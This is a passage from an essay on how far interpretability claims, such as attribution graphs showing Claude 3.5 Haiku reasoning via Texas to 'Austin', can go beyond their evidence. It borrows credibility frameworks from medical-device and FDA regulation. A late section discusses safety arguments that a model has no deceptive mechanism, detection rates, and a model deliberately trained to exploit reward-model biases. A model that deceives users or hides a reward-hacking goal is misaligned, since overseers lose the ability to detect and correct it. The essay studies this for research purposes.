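The other difference is what people use the models for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nature reserve 20 kilometres from the nearest road or farm receives 30 kilograms of nitrogen a year from farms and 10 from roads. The Dutch model would give 30 from farms and 0 from roads. Its total would be a quarter too low, which might be tolerable, but the farms' share would rise from 75% to 100%. Politicians wanted to know who should cut emissions, and the simplification largely decided the answer. Similarly, the surrogate that drops $x_2$ is a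 reasonable idealization for predicting $y$ but is misleading about how much each input influences $y$.

Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance methods, and methods that explain a decision by giving a change to the input that would reverse it, fail as idealizations, and she suggests remedies. Her question also helps sort the simplifications in a replacement model. Freezing attention does little harm to an explanation of what the network does with the word "Sally", but a lot to an explanation of how it found the word. The sparsity penalty of a cross-layer transcoder is closer to the nitrogen model. It can shorten the path from prompt to answer, which misleads a reader who wants to know how many steps the network takes.

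### Agreeing with every observation

A more cautious option is to make no claim about hidden reasoning. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping one surrogate for a model's whole working life, along with a record of all the model's observed behavior. The idea comes from constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims at theories that fit what we can observe, whether or not they are true about the rest. In the paper's running example, a classifier predicts whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, has reached a target age. Fish farmers, wholesalers and auditors would all consult the same surrogate, so they wouldn't get incompatible answers.

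The surrogate must agree with the black box on every available observation. One mismatch makes it inadequate, and whoever maintains it must then revise it. This is stricter than ordinary practice, which tolerates some error on observed cases, but looser in that it guarantees nothing about unobserved cases. The surrogate $\hat y = x_1$ would fail on the first input with a non-zero $x_2$. A list of past inputs and outputs would pass, so Müller and colleagues need further criteria, such as compactness and ease of understanding, to choose among adequate surrogates.

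How much a replacement must get right depends on what counts as an observation. Van Fraassen's caution concerned things that nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. When researchers have a network's weights, they can observe its activations and the effects of changing them. Müller and colleagues allow the record to include extra measurements from the black box. The lookup table is adequate if the record contains only the XOR network's inputs and outputs, but adding one run with the intermediate results deleted refutes it. With enough such runs, requiring only that a replacement agree with the record comes close to requiring the right mechanism.

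### Intervening and translating

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model explains a mechanism only if its variables correspond to parts of the target and the dependencies between them correspond to causal relations between those parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts mechanistic models with merely descriptive ones, which don't aim to capture a system's causal structure. An emulator of a wing's drag is descriptive in this sense, whereas a replacement model is supposed to be mechanistic.

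This raises the question of which parts count. Researchers can divide a network into neurons, attention heads, or features that depend on how someone trained a transcoder. When they train a larger dictionary of features, one feature often splits into several, and many researchers conclude that they haven't yet found the true units. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true decomposition. A biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and each level has its own mechanisms. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

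The framework of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, makes this precise. Let $L$ be the target and $H$ a simpler model of it. A translation $\tau$ turns the inputs, internal values and outputs of $L$ into those of $H$. An intervention $i$ fixes some internal values of $L$, and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on $H$. Write $L_i(x)$ for the state that $L$ reaches from input $x$ under the intervention. Then $H$ is an abstraction of $L$ if

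$$\tau\bigl(L_i(x)\bigr) = H_{\omega(i)}\bigl(\tau(x)\bigr)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ in a chosen set $I$. The left side intervenes on the target and then translates the result. The right side translates first and then intervenes on the simpler model.

Suppose a network computes $xy + z$. Its first layer stores $p = 10xy$, and its second layer outputs $p/10 + z$. The simpler model has one intermediate variable, $P = xy$, and outputs $P + z$. The translation is $P = p/10$. With $x = 2$, $y = 3$ and $z = 4$, the network stores 60 and outputs 10. If a researcher changes the stored value to 70, the network outputs 11. The changed value translates to $P = 7$, and the simpler model also outputs $7 + 4 = 11$.

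The lookup table in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* fails this condition. Deleting the XOR network's intermediate results changes a true answer to false, but the same deletion in the table leaves the answer true.

Passing is weaker evidence if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose a second network computes $xy + z$ by copying $x$ and $y$ in its first layer and doing all the arithmetic in its second, and the translation multiplies the two copies to get $P$. If a researcher sets the copies to 5 and 2 when $z = 4$, the network outputs $10 + 4 = 14$, and so does the simpler model with $P = 10$. The condition holds even though the translation computed the product, which the network had not yet done at that stage. Allowing only linear translations would exclude this case. A transcoder's encoder is a linear function followed by a threshold,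 so it can do less of the network's computation than an arbitrary translation could, but it can still do some.

The set $I$ matters as much. If $I$ contains no interventions, a local replacement model satisfies the condition by construction on the prompt it was built for. If $I$ contains the perturbations that Ameisen and colleagues made in both models, the condition holds only roughly.

Several simpler models, at different levels of detail, can satisfy the condition for the same network, so the condition does not require a single true decomposition, though it still rules out a great many models.

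Error nodes cause a separate difficulty because they correspond to something in the network but nobody can interpret them. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuits that Samuel Marks and colleagues built from the features of sparse autoencoders. The circuits they interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour on the task. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The researchers could still use the same kind of circuit to edit the model's behaviour, so the interpreted parts had real effects, but they relied on error nodes that nobody had explained.

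### What a replacement explains

Whether a replacement explains the network depends on the kind of claim. A replacement can predict the network's outputs, but it doesn't explain them. Knowing that a replacement also answers "Austin" doesn't tell anyone why Haiku does. The exception is when people use the replacement instead of the network, as the car insurer might, because the replacement is then the system that needs explaining. For a language model, this would currently mean accepting a much worse model.

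A surrogate can explain, in an ordinary sense, how the target depends on its inputs, whatever the surrogate's internal steps are. People who ask why the bank refused a loan usually want to know what would have led to a different decision. "Your debts were too high, and your income hardly mattered" is a true answer if, in the bank's own model, lowering the debts would change the decision and changing the income would have little effect. To support such an answer, the surrogate has to be accurate when inputs vary separately, and its error has to be small compared with the influence in question. An 8% error doesn't rule out concluding that $x_1$ dominates, but it leaves open whether a second input has a 5% share of the influence or none. Engineers use emulators to make claims of this kind, and their practice is a good precedent for making them about neural networks. It doesn't support claims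 about mechanism, which engineers don't make on this basis.

The replacement explains the network's internal steps only as far as its parts and their effects correspond to the network's own. Fleisher may be right that people can understand a decision without this correspondence, but they would then understand only what the decision depended on, and an attribution graph is meant to show the internal steps too. Suppose a graph has forty edges, and interventions on the original network have confirmed six of them, including those on the path through Texas. Those six explain part of how Haiku answers that prompt, while the other thirty-four describe the replacement and are still hypotheses about Haiku.

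## Writing a claim that says no more than the evidence

A researcher who has confirmed six of forty edges can claim something about Haiku, but still has to decide how much. Engineers who use simulations to support decisions about medical devices face the same problem, and they start by asking what would happen if the simulation were wrong.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard V&V 40 covers computer models of medical devices. V&V stands for verification, which checks that software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements. An engineer following the standard first names the question of interest (the specific decision or concern the model should help with), then the context of use (the model's role in answering that question). Next she rates the model's influence (how much the answer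 depends on it compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. These two ratings determine the model risk, and the higher the risk, the more demanding the credibility goals.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes these opening steps from V&V 40 in a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), and applies them to two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else would inform the choice. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment. Together, these make the model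 risk high.

An AI system uses images to check the fill level of every vial of Drug B. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the system's influence low and the model risk medium.

The consequence rating doesn't account for the model's role, so if the vial manufacturer adds a check, only the model's influence falls. *Context of Use Table*, a one-page template for such ratings, suggests judging influence by asking how the decision might change without the model.

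Under V&V 40, the engineer sets the credibility goals before she runs the simulation. A NAFEMS webinar on the standard presents this as a way to limit the amount of simulation, testing and paperwork. Setting the goals first also stops her from choosing ones that her results happen to meet. If she can't meet the goals, she can redefine the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the goals, according to slides from NIBIB, a US biomedical research institute. This is honest as long as she then claims the model is credible only for the narrower use.

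### Who sets the required level

According to NAFEMS's *Credibility is Everything*, NASA's standard for models and simulations (NASA-STD-7009) sets a required level for each verification and validation activity at each level of risk, whereas the V&V 40 committee wanted each organisation to take responsibility for determining and communicating its own risk. Fixed requirements are harder to argue down, and they suit an agency whose projects resemble one another. They would be difficult to write for interpretability, where nobody yet knows which tests best predict that a claim will hold. Under V&V 40's approach, though, an organisation has a motive to rate its own risk as low. An AI company that publishes a claim about its own model has the same motive, so readers need to see its risk ratings and the reasons for them.

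FDA reduces this problem by commenting on the ratings. In the draft guidance, it strongly encourages companies to discuss model risk and planned tests with the agency before testing. Its final guidance on device simulations, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers physics-based and mechanistic models. It uses V&V 40 but excludes standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes. A transcoder is a learned model, so the draft on AI in drug decisions is the closer precedent. In that draft, FDA asks for test data independent of the training data, a confidence interval for every performance estimate, and monitoring of models that stay in use.

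The AI guidance is still a draft. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list that runs from January to 20 October 2026, contains no final version. In January 2026 the agency and its European counterpart released ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, which FDA (2026) describes as a foundation for good practice. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports that FDA's drug centre also plans guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. However, turnover among senior staff has made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

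*Trustworthiness in Simulation*, an article by the company ESRD, objects that the ASME and NASA standards are about process, so an engineer can carry out every required activity and still not know the size of the error in the quantity that matters for her decision. ESRD sells simulation software, but the objection is fair. A researcher could likewise report a replacement score, a reconstruction error and several interventions without saying how often claims like his turn out to be true.

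### The Dallas claim, step by step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues' question of interest is whether Haiku first works out that the state is Texas or recalls "Austin" by some shortcut, such as having memorised a similar sentence.

In this context of use, the attribution graph only suggests what to change in Haiku, and the interventions then test those suggestions. The graph therefore has less influence than the AI model has for Drug A, but its influence isn't low, because the transcoder also supplies the features that the researchers change. If the claim only appears in a research paper, a mistake has small consequences, so a modest goal is enough, such as getting the direction of the main effects right on one prompt.

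Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by hand. One path in their graph runs from Dallas through Texas to "Austin". In another, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital, and these promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the "Austin" features. The researchers therefore conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut.

They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They then suppressed each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activation:

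| Group suppressed | Falls | Largely unchanged | What Haiku says instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, "Austin" | naming a capital | another state's capital |
| capital | naming a capital, "Austin" | Texas | |
| naming a capital | | | something other than a capital |

Since the method guarantees some of the agreement on features, the researchers put most weight on changes in Haiku's answer.

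Suppressing the Dallas features can't distinguish the two routes, since both begin at Dallas. Swapping the Texas features for California ones is more informative. The researchers traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a similar graph, with California features where the Texas ones had been. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had used only the shortcut, it should have kept answering "Austin", because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

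Alternatively, California features might promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. The swap would then show what those features can do when forced on, but little about what the Texas features normally do. To check, the researcher could repeat the swap on a prompt that asks for the state's largest city. If the features represent the state, Haiku should answer "Los Angeles".

### This prompt, prompts like it, and the whole model

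The narrowest version of the claim is that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this prompt, features for Texas contribute to the answer "Austin". The existing evidence supports this reasonably well. The largest-city test would strengthen the evidence, as would suppressing an unrelated group of equally active features for comparison. Claiming that the Texas route provides most of the support for "Austin" would require more evidence, because the graph also contains the shortcut. The researcher would have to suppress the Texas features at several strengths, with attention free to respond, and measure how much of the support for "Austin" remains.

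Two traced prompts are far too few to support a broader claim, such as "When Haiku correctly names the capital of the state containing a US city, features for that state contribute to the answer." The researcher would need to draw cities at random from a list, write down a prediction for each, and include small towns and names that several states share, such as Springfield. Dallas and Austin probably appear together in a lot of text, so the shortcut may be unusually strong there, and the answer for a small town might depend more on the state. He would also have to vary the wording and choose the state features by a rule, since grouping them by hand leaves room for judgement.

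His choice of denominator matters as much as his sample. Suppose he draws 60 cities and Haiku names the right capital for 54 of them. The transcoder has recognisable state features for 45 of those, and the swap works for 40. He could report a success rate of 89% (40 of 45), but his claim is about all 54. The swap succeeded on 74% of them, and he has no result for another nine. If state features contribute in all nine, the true figure could be as high as 91%, so an honest report would give the range from 74% to 91%.

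When the researchers swapped features in Haiku, they had to inject the new features more strongly when these represented something other than a US state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism. The claim should therefore cover only US cities until someone has tested provinces and countries separately.

The broadest version of the claim is "Haiku reasons in steps." This could mean that Haiku sometimes does so, which one good case can establish, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their own examples as existence proofs. Most readers will take it to mean that Haiku usually does so, and then the researcher has to specify which questions the claim covers. He could sample questions that require combining two facts, drawn from geography, history, medicine and other fields, and trace them all. But if he samples 100 questions, only 25 of the graphs are readable, and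 20 of those show an intermediate step, the share of sampled questions that Haiku answers in steps could be anywhere from 20% to 95%, because the other 75 are unknown.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in about half the poems they examined, and can't tell whether Haiku planned rhymes only in those poems or the transcoder lacked features for the others. They note that once someone has a hypothesis, simpler methods such as linear probing may be able to test it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact from a network's activations, so it doesn't depend on what the transcoder learned. It shows only that the fact is present, so the researcher would still have to change the activations to find out whether Haiku uses it.

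### Published successes

Lindsey and colleagues published graphs from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave them satisfying insight, and they call these examples "undoubtedly a biased sample". They tried to choose each case before running its validation experiments, but a reader still can't tell how many of the other cases would have passed those experiments.

Suppose one method explains 90% of prompts correctly and another explains 30%. If each team tried 100 prompts and published ten correct explanations, the two papers would look equally convincing. Publishing more successes would not help readers compare the methods unless the teams also reported how many prompts they tried and what happened on the rest.

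The figure of one quarter measures how often the researchers were satisfied with an explanation, and a satisfying explanation can be wrong, so it isn't an estimate of reliability. The prompts also weren't a random sample of what people ask Haiku. To estimate reliability, a team would have to choose the prompts in advance, trace all of them, apply the same interventions to each, and publish every result.

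According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the FDA similarly warns users of its database of alternatives to animal testing that a method's appearance in an earlier review is not general approval, because the review's conclusion may depend on the endpoint, product and data in that application.

### When a safety argument depends on the claim

Suppose a company argues that a model is safe to release because researchers traced its behaviour on many prompts and found no mechanism for deceiving users. The question of interest is now whether the model would deceive anyone on untested inputs. The consequence of a mistake is high. If the company has little other evidence, the surrogate's influence is also high, which puts the argument in the same category as Drug A.

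The safety claim also differs in form from the Dallas claim. A successful intervention is direct evidence that the mechanism in the Dallas claim exists. The safety claim is that a mechanism doesn't exist, which leaves nothing to intervene on, so the evidence for it is only as good as the method's chance of finding such a mechanism if there were one.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a deceptive mechanism. If tracing would find it 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm, then after finding nothing the probability is

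$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} = 0.072.$$

The search has reduced the estimated risk from 10% to 7.2%. With a detection rate of 95%, the same result would have reduced it to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues expect their methods to be closer to the weaker case. They write that finding no problems would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, since there is a significant chance they would have missed the problem.

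Researchers could measure the detection rate by training models with a known hidden behaviour and asking a team that doesn't know the behaviour to find it. Lindsey and colleagues traced one model that developers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Features for those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. This shows that the method can find a planted goal, but one model is too few to estimate a detection rate. By the same calculation as for thirty interventions, the method would have to find the planted behaviour in 59 models without a miss to rule out a detection rate below 95%. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

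People may also choose untested inputs to look for failures, and a sample of ordinary prompts can't show how often they will find them. The evidence gets out of date, too. FDA's draft would have companies repeat some of the tests when a change to a model affects its performance, and researchers should likewise recheck their claims whenever the developer trains the network further.

FDA's draft lists five possible responses when the evidence falls short, and each has a counterpart here. The company can add other evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour, which lowers the surrogate's influence. It can test the surrogate more rigorously or train it on more data. It can introduce controls, such as monitoring the model's outputs or limiting its access to other systems. It can use a different method of explanation. Or it can drop the claim that no such mechanism exists and say only that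 researchers looked for one on certain prompts and didn't find it.

### What to report

A short list of entries is enough for a reader to compare a claim with its evidence. The table gives these entries for the narrowest version of the Dallas claim and marks tests that have not yet been run as "to do".

| Entry | For the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|
| Claim | Features for Texas contribute to the answer "Austin". |
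| Target | Claude 3.5 Haiku, as released in October 2024 |
| Surrogate | Local replacement model built from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, with attention patterns fixed |
| Range | This one prompt. The Oakland prompt has a similar graph, but other cities and wordings are outside the claim. |
| Error measure | The graph's replacement score, and the predicted and actual change in the logit for "Austin" |
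| Interventions | Groups suppressed, with strengths and layers. Swapping Texas for California gave "Sacramento". To do: the largest-city prompt, an unrelated group of features, and several strengths with attention free to respond. |
| Failures | About three in four of all the prompts tried gave no satisfying insight. Some swaps needed stronger injections. The share of the answer that comes from the direct Dallas route is unknown. |
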